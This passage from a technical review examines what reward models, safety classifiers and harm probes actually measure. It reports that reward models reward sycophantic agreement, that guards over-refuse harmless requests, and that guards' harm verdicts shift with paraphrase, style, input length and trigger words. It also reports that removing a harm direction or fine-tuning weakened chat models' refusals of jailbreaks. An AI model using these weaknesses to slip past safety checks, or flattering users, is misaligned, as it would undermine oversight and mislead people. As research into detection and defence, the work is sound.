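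To find the direction for length, they took pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one wordy, and subtracted the average activations of the concise answers from those of the wordy ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$. They then removed from each reply's final activations $h$ whatever lay along it:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

With a linear scoring head, $r = w_r^\top h + b$, the new score follows directly:

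$$r' = r - (p^\top h)(w_r^\top p)$$

Removing the direction therefore lowers an answer's score by the answer's position along the direction times the head's weight on that direction. Suppose the weight is 0.5, a wordy answer lies at 3 and a concise one at 1. The wordy answer loses 1.5 points and the concise one 0.5, so the wordy answer's advantage shrinks by a point. If the weight is negative, removal helps the wordy answer instead. If the direction also carries information about whether an answer is correct, the score loses that information too.

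| Feature | What the researchers compared | Result | Effect of removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct answers of about 171 and 477 words, each against a wrong answer | The oldest model favoured long answers, and several newer ones penalised them | The gap shrank |
| Overconfidence | Answers with and without an opening expression of doubt | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged | The penalty for doubt shrank in all five models |
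| Answer order | The same options in different positions | Results shifted by 2 to 28% with position | The variation shrank clearly in three models |
| Sycophancy | Questions where the user suggests a wrong answer | Models went along with the user 24 to 63% of the time | Wrongful agreement fell only at the cost of helpful agreement or something else |
| Model style | How typical a reply is of one language model compared with others | Correlations with reward of about 0.1 on average, and up to 0.4 | Fein and colleagues class it as resistant, because style is tangled up with content |

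The length results show why measuring a correlation is a poor substitute for editing the text. On a general benchmark, one of the newer models gave longer replies higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.27), even though it was among those that penalised padding in the mathematics test. This may be because longer replies are better on average. In the oldest model, removing the length direction cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five models fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

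Sycophancy, the tendency to favour replies that agree with the user, reveals more about what a score represents. Fein and colleagues counted only questions for which a reward model had scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion, so the information needed to rank the answers was available. When the user proposed a wrong answer, even the least sycophantic model favoured it about a quarter of the time.

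That resembles the human simulator in the vault story, because a user who believes something false may be pleased to see it repeated. A simpler explanation is that the reward model favours replies that repeat words from the user's message. In either case, the scores shifted in favour of false replies, but the questions were about facts rather than harm. A closer test for harm would have the user propose a dangerous dose and compare the scores of a reply that endorses it and one that corrects it.

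### Edits to harmful replies

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of replies that a reward model had already ranked. They had GPT-4o make the preferred reply worse, or the other reply better, in one of 15 respects, including harmlessness, clarity and whether it avoids answering. They then counted how often the reward model's preference flipped.

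They compared three reward models from the OpenAssistant project on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, which only one of the models had seen in training. That model, v2, was most sensitive to edits that changed the preferred reply's harmlessness, neutrality, handling of sensitive matters, or avoidance of answering. The other two models ranked the 15 attributes fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but their correlations with v2 were only 0.16 and 0.10. One of them differs from v2 only in its training data, so the training data probably caused the difference.

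This shows that harmlessness training makes a reward model sensitive to something that changes when a reply becomes more harmful, but not whether that something is harm or refusal. The preferred reply to a dangerous request is often a refusal, and GPT-4o can hardly make it more harmful without also making it less of a refusal.

A single flip proves little without a baseline, because random edits often flip the choice too. On the harmlessness pairs, at least one of the 15 targeted edits to the preferred reply flipped the choice in 76% of cases. When GPT-4o made 15 random changes instead, the figure was 64%. The random changes altered the meaning more, so they are only a rough control.

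In one example, about betting on dog fights, v2 reacted to the wrong things. The preferred reply avoided answering the question. Making that reply disrespectful or factually wrong raised its score. Adding detail on how to identify a winning dog raised the rejected reply's score, in one case above that of the original refusal. Harm can't easily explain these score increases, and a careful rater would probably not approve of them either. Length might partly explain the increase from added detail, since v2 is the oldest model in Fein and colleagues' tests, the one that strongly favoured longer replies. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar preference for disrespectful wording in two larger reward models.

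Formatting seems to matter less in comparisons about safety. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pairs of replies that differed only in whether they had formatting such as bold type and lists. They found internal features that responded to the formatting and switched them off in six reward models. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on benchmark comparisons where the worse reply had the better formatting, but fell by 0.8 points on the benchmark's safety questions.

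Sun and colleagues conclude that strong signals from the content dominate safety judgements. The small change in the safety figure doesn't establish this, because the figure averages over comparisons where formatting helps, hurts or makes no difference, so gains and losses can cancel out. The mathematics figure changed even less, by 0.3 points.

The accuracy before the intervention is better evidence. One model, from the developer Skywork, scored 96.5% on safety across three equally weighted levels of difficulty. Even if it was perfect on the two easier levels, it must have scored at least 89.5% on the hardest, where formatting favours the worse reply. Its accuracy at that level across all subjects was only 47.3%. So formatting rarely decided this model's safety comparisons, although a preference for refusals could have decided many of them. The model's general accuracy did fall, from 65.5%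 to 61.0%, when the researchers added small courtesies to the worse replies.

### Trigger words and risky topics

Safety classifiers output a harm verdict, so an edit that changes it bears directly on harm scores. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that guards treat as signs of harm. They ranked the words in the training data by local mutual information:

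$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $w$ is a word and $y$ is a label. The value is high if the word is common and the label is more frequent among texts that contain it than among texts that don't. If the label is equally frequent in both, the value is zero, however common the word is.

The researchers drew words from the 100 with the highest values for the harmful label and joined them into ungrammatical strings. They expected a guard to pass these strings because they contain no request. But WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of the strings as they got longer, which did not happen with strings of random words. Words associated with the safe label moved verdicts on real requests toward safe, weakly in WildGuard and more strongly in NemoGuard.

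Many words on the harmful list aren't alarming. Harmful requests in WildGuard's training data tend to be commands, so ordinary verbs such as "write" and "create" predict the harmful label. Harmless commands use these verbs too. The random strings control for the lack of grammar, but they probably also contain rarer words, and a guard may treat any jumble of familiar words differently from a jumble of rarer ones.

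For ordinary requests, Tasawong and colleagues estimated the effect of vocabulary by shuffling the words and scoring the result, then subtracted part of that score from the original. The strongest version of this correction for words associated with harm raised WildGuard's precision, the share of flagged requests that were harmful, from 69.2% to 75.0%, averaged over six test sets. But WildGuard's recall, the share of harmful requests that it flagged, fell from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the words had helped it catch harmful requests as well as causing false alarms.

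Two of those test sets measure over-refusal. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process, along with harmful requests in similar language. OR-Bench is larger and contains harmless requests that seem risky, written by a language model, along with harmful ones. The table gives Tasawong and colleagues' results for five guards from 2024 and 2025, though newer guards may do better.

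| Guard | XSTest precision | XSTest recall | OR-Bench precision | OR-Bench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 77.9 | 86.5 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 95.7 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 81.8 |
| Aegis-Defensive 7B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 38.6 | 98.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 98.4 | 91.5 | 39.9 | 99.2 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 83.0 | 92.5 | 46.1 | 94.2 |

WildGuard's results on XSTest are evidence against the simplest keyword explanation. Tasawong and colleagues counted how many of the words in each request came from their two lists. In XSTest's harmless requests, 29% of the words were associated with the safe label and 13% with the harmful label, compared with 36% and 14% in its harmful requests. A guard that relied on these words alone would miss most of the harmful requests, but WildGuard caught more than nine in ten with few false alarms. It must use something else, perhaps the meaning of the request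 or words that aren't on the lists, such as the name of the thing to be killed.

On OR-Bench, about three in five of WildGuard's flags were wrong. The set has 683 harmful requests, so WildGuard flagged roughly 1,020 harmless requests along with about 680 harmful ones. That is a lot of false alarms, but comparing the two tests directly is risky because precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests.

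Tasawong and colleagues attribute these errors to vocabulary, because OR-Bench's harmless requests contain far more words associated with harm than the harmless requests in WildGuard's training data. But OR-Bench's harmless requests also deal with riskier subjects, so a guard that flagged whole topics would make much the same errors. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of requests on the same topic with different vocabulary.

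Some of the errors may also be disagreements about the label. Tasawong and colleagues illustrate wrongful rejection with a request, labelled safe, for a social media campaign that discusses obesity and describes people who are overweight. A rater who imagines a cruel campaign might well disagree with that label.

### Paraphrases and long inputs

A paraphrase changes many surface features at once but is supposed to preserve the meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example with two harmless, human-written refusals. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have caused the difference, although the sentences differ in other ways too.

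For a larger test, they had a small language model paraphrase replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection about hateful language, and ran the paraphrases through six guards. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently classified as safe, and for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe, depending on the guard.

The high figures probably overstate the role of wording, because a reply is counted if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of a different verdict, ten paraphrases would produce at least one change about 40% of the time. Round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that the confidently unsafe group contained few replies.

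The paraphrases may also be at fault. The same small model wrote them and checked that they kept the meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, more than 90% of the pairs it accepted as close in meaning were in fact close. But a chat model may tone down a hateful sentence when asked to rephrase it, and a guard that tracked harm should then change its verdict. Softening would produce the pattern that Pinneri and Louizos found, with many changes from unsafe to safe and few the other way.

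Some replies that guards had confidently called safe were rewritten in unusual styles, such as legal language. This changed the verdict of the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, IBM's classifier, on 18.9% of the replies, compared with only 0.06% for ordinary paraphrases. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 6.5% and 0.25%. Softening can't explain these results, so the guards were responding to style unless the rewriting added something harmful.

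Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. Verdicts changed less often across ordinary paraphrases, and accuracy on human-labelled replies from BeaverTails improved by about 2.5% on average. The accuracy gain depended on the target score. When the target was the average score of the paraphrases, the guards became consistent partly by scoring almost everything as safer, and their accuracy fell. A guard can therefore be consistent without tracking meaning. Even with the better target, the guards still had trouble with safe replies in unusual styles, and in Granite Guardian the share of these with a changed verdict rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

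Length affects guards differently from reward models. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guard configurations and found that the guards detected harmful text less often as the input grew. Most of the drop occurred because the harmful text made up a smaller share of the longer inputs. Detection fell much less in a control condition that kept this share constant. The rate at which guards passed harmless text changed little on average.

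The harm in these inputs stayed the same, so a guard that tracked it perfectly would have kept detecting it. In the six guards that Chen and colleagues examined internally, the harmful passage received less attention as it made up less of the text, and the gap between the "unsafe" and "safe" outputs narrowed. When they strengthened attention to the passage in selected parts of the network, detection rose by up to 6.4 points, while doing the same in an equal number of randomly chosen parts did not help. This suggests that the failure isn't a learned preference for long texts, since the guards could recognise at least some of the missed harm once enough of the signal reached their output.

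## Probes that read harm from activations

Editing a text can show what changes a guard's verdict, but not what information the network had available. Probes address the second question. To train a harm probe, a researcher collects requests that raters have labelled harmful or harmless and runs them through a language model whose weights stay fixed. The researcher records the activations at one layer and one token, usually the last, which gives a vector $h$ of several thousand numbers for each request. Training then chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the probe's score

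$$s = w^\top h + b$$

is positive for the harmful requests and negative for the harmless ones.

A reward model's scoring head has the same form as a probe. The main difference is that training a reward model also adjusts the network beneath the head, while training a probe leaves the network unchanged. A harm probe is therefore a safety classifier. It learns from the same kind of labels as a guard model and can pick up the same shortcuts, so its score could likewise represent harm, rated harm or a surface cue.

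Much of this work uses chat models rather than guards or reward models. The results still matter for guards, because developers build guards from the same language models. Llama Guard 3, for example, is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. But fine-tuning changes the activations, so harm may be easier or harder to read from the guard's activations than from the chat model's.

### What a probe's accuracy has to beat

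Two groups of texts can be easy to separate for trivial reasons. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave chat models the same questions with and without a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. In the later layers, a linear classifier could separate the two versions almost perfectly. In another experiment, on scientific abstracts, they left out two subjects because these had fewer abstracts than some of the networks had dimensions. With so few texts, a linear classifier can separate them however they are labeled.

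A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn. The researcher keeps the texts and their activations but replaces the harm labels with arbitrary ones that follow a fixed rule. For example, a coin toss for each opening word could decide whether requests that start with that word are labelled 0 or 1. A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising which words got which label. If it scores 95% on harm and 93% on the coin-toss labels, the harm score is weak evidence that the activations represent harm. A score of 60% on the coin-toss labels would instead mean that harm is much easier to read from the activations than an arbitrary property of the same texts.

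Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, ran a related check on a detector called HERALD. At each layer, HERALD measures how far a request's activations lie along a direction that separates harmful from harmless training examples. A tiny network then classifies the request from seven numbers that summarize these readings, such as the reading at the last layer. The average F1 score was between 86.3 and 89.3 on three chat models, and between 76.9 and 79.9 when random directions replaced the learned ones. The learned directions added only about nine points. The rest came from differences between the texts that show up along almost any direction, perhaps including their length or topic.

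Even a probe that easily beats its controls shows only that harm can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it. If a reward model's scoring head gives no weight to the probe's direction in the final activations, removing that direction leaves the score unchanged, however accurate the probe is. At earlier layers, no single weight shows whether a direction affects the score, so researchers have to alter the direction and measure whether the score changes.

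Mohammad and Bayazıt took 200 jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards) that the chat models normally refused, and removed HERALD's direction at the layer where its reading rose fastest. Refusals fell from 94.5% to 61.0% in one model and from 93.0% to 58.5% in another. Removing the direction at an early or late layer lowered refusals by less than 7 percentage points. The models therefore used something along this direction in the middle layers. Ruling out general damage would also require removing a random direction at the same layer. The experiment also measured refusals rather than judgements of harm, and a model could refuse for other reasons.

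### Probes that learned the data set

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of probe that other researchers had proposed as a safety detector. They trained linear probes on chat models' last-layer activations at the last token, using one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones for each probe. Accuracy consistently exceeded 98% on held-out requests from the same two sets.

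They then tested the probes on new collections, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range across the seven models.

| Harmful training requests | Harmless Dolly requests passed | Harmful HarmBench requests flagged | Harmful AdvBench requests flagged |
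|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Some of these probes did worse than chance. The probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions on the 70-billion-parameter Llama flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly requests but only 0.5% of the harmful HarmBench ones. It must have responded to something more common in the harmless set. Grammar is a plausible candidate, because Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. Many harmful requests in AdvBench are also instructions, so a probe that had learned to flag questions would miss them.

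In the first of three follow-up studies, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences. Its accuracy on familiar collections ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. Because these counts are enough to sort the collections, a probe's 98% accuracy doesn't show that it detects anything beyond wording. The classifier's result doesn't show that the probe relies on wording either, since different rules can fit the same data. A later test also suggests that wording is enough. Probes on the first layer, where the network has done little more than look up each token, already reached 94.2% to 97.9%.

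For the second study, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones and kept the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes that had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original collections correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless and flagged the other 63% to 92% as harmful. In a table caption, Wang and colleagues incorrectly describe this as high accuracy on the rewritten requests.

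In the third study, GPT-4o rephrased the rewritten requests but kept their harmless content, and accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The next table shows how often the probe flagged requests for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one collection, AdvBench.

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | About 99% | Not reported |
| Harmless content | 79% | 4% |

The probe responded much more to phrasing than to content. Making the content harmless lowered the share of flagged requests by about 20 percentage points, and changing the phrasing as well lowered it by another 75. Testing harmful requests in the new phrasing would show whether the probe could recognise harm without the familiar sentence patterns.

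The rewriting may have exaggerated the effect of phrasing. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and gave "book" for "bomb" as an example. Some of the results probably read oddly, and paraphrasing would tend to remove that oddness. The probe's training data also included no harmless requests in AdvBench's style. The guard had a similar gap, a lack of examples of harmful replies with refusal phrases, but that gap produced misses, while this one produces false alarms.

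Wang and colleagues also tested the probes on the harmless half of XSTest, whose prompts contain alarming words, and found false-alarm rates of 40% to 80%. They attribute the false alarms to these trigger words. But many XSTest prompts are short how-to questions, as are many harmful requests, so the question format could also explain the result. Testing the same questions with and without the trigger words would help separate the two explanations.

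### What the failures say about the activations

Wang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the probes they trained learned to tell one collection from another, partly by harmful content but mostly by features that didn't carry over. The results don't settle whether the activations also contained a usable signal of harm.

A small invented example shows how a probe can miss such a signal. Suppose two numbers describe each request. The first is 3 if the request is phrased like those in the harmful collection and −3 if it is phrased like those in the harmless one. The second is 1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it isn't. In the training data, phrasing and harm always go together, so every harmful request sits at (3, 1) and every harmless one at (−3, −1). The linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which is the kind Wang and colleagues used, scores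 a request as

$$s = 3 \times \text{phrasing} + 1 \times \text{harm}.$$

A harmless request in the harmful collection's phrasing gets $3 \times 3 - 1 = 8$, a false alarm. A harmful request in the harmless collection's phrasing gets $-9 + 1 = -8$, a miss. A probe that used only the second number would label every request correctly. The second number had little effect on this probe's scores because phrasing varied more and predicted the training labels equally well.

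This can happen far more easily with real activations. Wang and colleagues used at most 500 requests from each collection and held back a fifth for testing, so each probe had at most 800 training examples. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so many different directions would separate those examples perfectly, and the training data can't show which of them tracks harm.

Wang and colleagues tested whether three of the models could recognise harm by asking them directly whether requests were safe. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each of four collections. They conclude that the limitation lies in the probes rather than in the models' comprehension. That is probably right, but the test has two weaknesses. The four collections included AdvBench and Alpaca, which can be told apart by counting words, so a model could get most of the answers right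 from vocabulary. Adding a question also changes the activations, and a model might work out whether a request is harmful only when someone asks. Asking about the rewritten requests would have been a harder test.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions, where the harmful requests and their harmless rewrites overlapped. They take this as a sign that sentence structure shapes the activations more than meaning does. But they used principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the data vary most. In the invented example, the first direction would be phrasing, and a plot that showed only phrasing would not show harm even if the activations encoded it perfectly.

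### Harm and refusal at different tokens

A better test uses cases where harm appears without the features that usually accompany it, or the reverse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for refusal, using harmful requests that chat models accepted and harmless requests that they refused. It tested two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

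They read the activations at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token before the model's reply, which comes after a few markers that close the user's turn. They chose these places because the models' refusals depended heavily on the closing markers. At each place and layer, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests to get one centre, and those of accepted harmless requests to get another. The difference between a new request's similarities to the two centres gives its score:

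$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive score means the request is closer to the harmful centre.

At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept were mostly closer to the harmful centre, and activations for harmless requests that it went on to refuse were closer to the harmless centre. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model would refuse the request. Probes usually use the last token before the reply, so they may detect an upcoming refusal instead of harm.

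Zhao and colleagues then computed two directions. The harmfulness direction, measured at the end of the request, runs from the harmless centre to the harmful one. The refusal direction, measured just before the reply, runs from the accepted centre to the refused one. Adding either to the activations could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate at the best layer was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. But the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

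To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. This reverses the usual link between refusal and harm, because "No" now means the request is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's answer about harm and doesn't just make it say no.

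The comparison was slightly uneven because Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question about harm, but applied the refusal direction to all the tokens. They did so because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they applied it only to the request. They partly addressed this problem in a further experiment, where they took directions from several token positions and applied each to the same tokens. The direction from the end of the request had the strongest effect on the answer in both models they tested.

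### A signal that changes by topic

The experiment separates harm from refusal more convincingly than from other features of the text. Zhao and colleagues took most of the refused harmful requests, and some of the accepted ones, from AdvBench and a similar collection. The refused harmless requests, and some of the accepted ones, came from XSTest. The requests could therefore have grouped by collection at the end of the request. This is a serious possibility because Wang and colleagues' probes learned to distinguish collections that included AdvBench and Alpaca, the other source of harmless requests. Grouping by collection could explain the scores at that position, but not why adding the direction changes a model's answer about harm.

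The signal also differed between kinds of harm. When Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each risk category in Qwen, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the others. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. They then tried to make the model call hateful or violent requests harmless by subtracting these harmfulness directions. Subtracting either that category's own direction or the one for adult content worked on every request. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning worked on only 32%, and subtracting the average of all the directions worked on 52%.

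Zhao and colleagues interpret the variation between harm directions as a detailed understanding of different risks, but differences in topic could also produce much of it. Subtracting the average of general harmless requests from the average of hateful ones gives a direction that includes everything distinctive about the topic of hate. Harmless requests about hate speech, such as questions about its history, would be a fairer baseline. Under either interpretation, a single direction for all harm looks unlikely in these models.

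### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm score into a safety classifier called Latent Guard. It averages $s(h)$ over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the result is positive. It needs no separate guard model and uses only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the centres.

Latent Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. The comparisons covered jailbreaks that had worked, harmful requests that the chat models had accepted, and harmless requests that the models had refused. On the refused harmless requests, Latent Guard was right 78.5% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% to 84.4% for Llama Guard 3.

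The test requests came largely from datasets that had also supplied examples for Latent Guard. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, which had supplied some of the examples for the harmless centre. The accepted harmful requests came mainly from SORRY-Bench, and the researchers had added refused requests from SORRY-Bench to the harmful pool. Llama Guard 3 had no such tailored examples, though its much larger training set may have contained similar text.

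Many texts in OpenAI's moderation data set are comments rather than requests, which made the data set less familiar to Latent Guard. With Qwen or Llama 3, it detected only 20% to 53% of the harmful texts in each category. After the researchers added about 50 harmful examples from the data set, detection rose to between 83% and 96%. They suggest these examples could come from a single category, sexual content, yet detection of hate also rose, from about 40% to over 90%.

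The activations may already have distinguished harmful from harmless comments, so that the guard needed only a few examples to find the boundary. But the added examples were all harmful, so they could also have taught the guard to flag anything that resembled this data set. The reported rates cover only harmful texts, so they don't show which explanation is right. With Llama 2, Latent Guard caught roughly 80% to 94% in each category of the same data, even without extra examples. But that version passed only 35.3% of the safe messages in ToxicChat, a collection of messages from users to a chatbot, so some of its success may come from flagging too much.

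Latent Guard also gives a clear example of a model that has information about harm but doesn't act on it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

### Varied framings and unfamiliar data

Larger and more varied training sets address some of the problems with Wang and colleagues' probes. Saglam and colleagues trained a probe on WildJailbreak, which has about 260,000 training prompts of four kinds: harmful and harmless requests, each phrased either directly or in the style of a jailbreak. The direct harmless requests resemble harmful ones in vocabulary or topic. A probe therefore can't predict the label perfectly from jailbreak style or alarming words alone.

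The probe read the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.98). Saglam and colleagues conclude that the activations clearly encode harm regardless of framing. Prompt length probably doesn't explain the result, because among jailbreak-style prompts, the harmful ones were longer on average in the training set (186 tokens against 155) but shorter in the test set (142 against 191).

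Framing could still explain part of the result. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts in the jailbreak style but only 210 harmless ones, along with 1,000 direct prompts of each kind. A detector that got every direct prompt right and flagged everything in the jailbreak style would be correct on 4,000 of 4,210 prompts, or 95%. Separate figures for direct and jailbreak-style prompts would be more informative. Saglam and colleagues report that their probe was more likely than the chat model to reject harmless prompts in the jailbreak style.

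Most of the test prompts also came from the same data set as the training prompts, as Saglam and colleagues acknowledge. However, they also tested 400 requests from HarmBench and report that their probe blocked nearly all direct harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 30.5% of harmful requests from that collection, which suggests that varied training data help a great deal. But Saglam and colleagues' probe was a six-layer network with 13.9 million parameters, which could have computed some of the harm verdict itself from simpler information in the activations. Training the same network on a control task would show how much it can learn on its own.

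Mohammad and Bayazıt provide a better test of transfer, because they trained HERALD on one data set and tested it on others. Trained on Aegis alone, HERALD reached F1 scores of 84.9 to 88.6 on HarmBench and 83.8 to 87.3 on XSTest. Across four such pairings, its scores were 2 to 13 points lower than with WildGuardMix training, a substantial drop but much smaller than the one Wang and colleagues found. Even with WildGuardMix, HERALD did worse on ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation data than on the other test sets, scoring between 62.7 and 74.6. Like Latent Guard, it still had trouble with text from unfamiliar settings.

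Because WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak share some source material, the researchers also tested HERALD on 412 WildJailbreak prompts that had little wording in common with the training set and used different kinds of disguise. HERALD's score on one model fell only from 98.4 to 95.7, so close overlap wasn't the main reason for its success.

Another of their findings is harder to explain if HERALD detects harm. They argue that a jailbreak hides its intent, which the network identifies gradually from layer to layer. If so, HERALD's harm reading should become high at a later layer for jailbreaks than for direct harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, it instead became high at about layer 7 for jailbreaks and layer 14 for direct requests, and another model showed a similar gap. The early rise is consistent with HERALD detecting the style of jailbreaks, which may be a surface cue. The same direction could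 pick up harm in direct requests and style in disguised ones.

### Testing the three readings with probes

Researchers can rule out a surface cue as the explanation for a probe's success by varying the cue and the harm separately in both training and testing. For phrasing, they would train a probe on all four combinations in the table for Llama 3.1 8B, test it on new sentence patterns, and report accuracy for each combination. They would need to do the same for vocabulary and topic. If the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests, those cues couldn't explain its success, though an untested one might. Researchers can also track the harm reading inside a guard as they reword a request without changing its aim.

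None of these probes can distinguish actual harm from what raters consider harmful, because they were all trained on someone's judgement of the text. To test for the difference, a researcher could collect medical answers that ordinary raters had passed as harmless and have pharmacists mark which ones give a dangerous dose. Since all of these answers have the same rating, a probe couldn't separate them by predicting the ratings. To prevent it from relying on large numbers, the set could include doses that are safe for one drug and dangerous for another. If a probe trained on some drugs then did better than chance on others, the activations would contain information about danger that the raters had missed.

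The researcher could then compare the probe's results with the guard's scores for the same answers. If the probe distinguished the dangerous answers from the safe ones but the guard scored them alike, the guard would contain the information without using it in its score, as one would expect if the score represents rated harm. A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because the guard might lack information about safe doses or might encode it in a form the probe can't read.

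## Sparse features found inside reward models

A probe can find only the property its training labels describe, so a researcher who suspects that a score depends on something else has to guess what to look for. Sparse autoencoders reduce this guesswork. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's activations using a few active features out of many thousands. It learns these features from the activations alone, without harm labels, and researchers then work out what each one responds to.

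### From activations to features

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used this method to study harm in two reward models. They built the models from versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and trained them on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Their autoencoder reads the activations $x$ three-quarters of the way through the network and computes

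$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The first step gives each of 16,384 features a strength, keeps the 64 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second step rebuilds the activations from those 64 features. Each column $f_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one feature. If a sentence activates feature 1 at strength 4 and feature 2 at strength 1.5, the autoencoder reconstructs its activations as $b + 4f_1 + 1.5f_2$ plus 62 other terms. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$.

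A single number in the activations usually reflects many properties of the text. Allowing only 64 active features pushes the autoencoder towards features that each respond to one recognisable thing, though it doesn't guarantee this. Shi and colleagues trained their autoencoder first on 100 million tokens of web text and then on the safety pairs, using only the activations at the last token of each sentence, which they expected to summarise the sentence.

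This training doesn't involve the reward, so a feature can help to rebuild the activations without affecting the score. If the autoencoder reads the final activations, the effect of each feature is easy to work out. Nadaf writes the score as

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w_r^\top f_i) + \text{constant},$$

where $w_r$ is the scoring head's weights. A feature with $w_r^\top f_i = -0.5$ and a strength of 4 lowers the score by 2 points. Shi and colleagues' autoencoder reads an earlier layer, however, and the layers above it can strengthen a feature, cancel it or ignore it. Their features therefore have no fixed effect on the score.

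### How a feature gets its name

At first a feature has only an index number. To name it, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues describe a way to test the resulting description. GPT-4 uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each token, and the researchers correlate the predictions with the real values. A description that is too broad or too narrow gives poor predictions. Features can also depend on the size of the autoencoder, so Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders of different sizes and described only the features that matched most closely between them.

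Even a good description of a feature may not show whether it has a causal effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a set of features in a small chat model that correlated with refusals, but only one of them produced the opening word that had the causal effect. Someone naming the features from the texts that activate them could reasonably have called several of them "refusal".

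### SAFER's safety features

Shi and colleagues could not inspect all 16,384 features, so they ranked them by how differently they responded to preferred and rejected replies. For each feature they added up its activations over all the preferred replies, giving $h_i^+$, and over all the rejected ones, giving $h_i^-$. The contrastive score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

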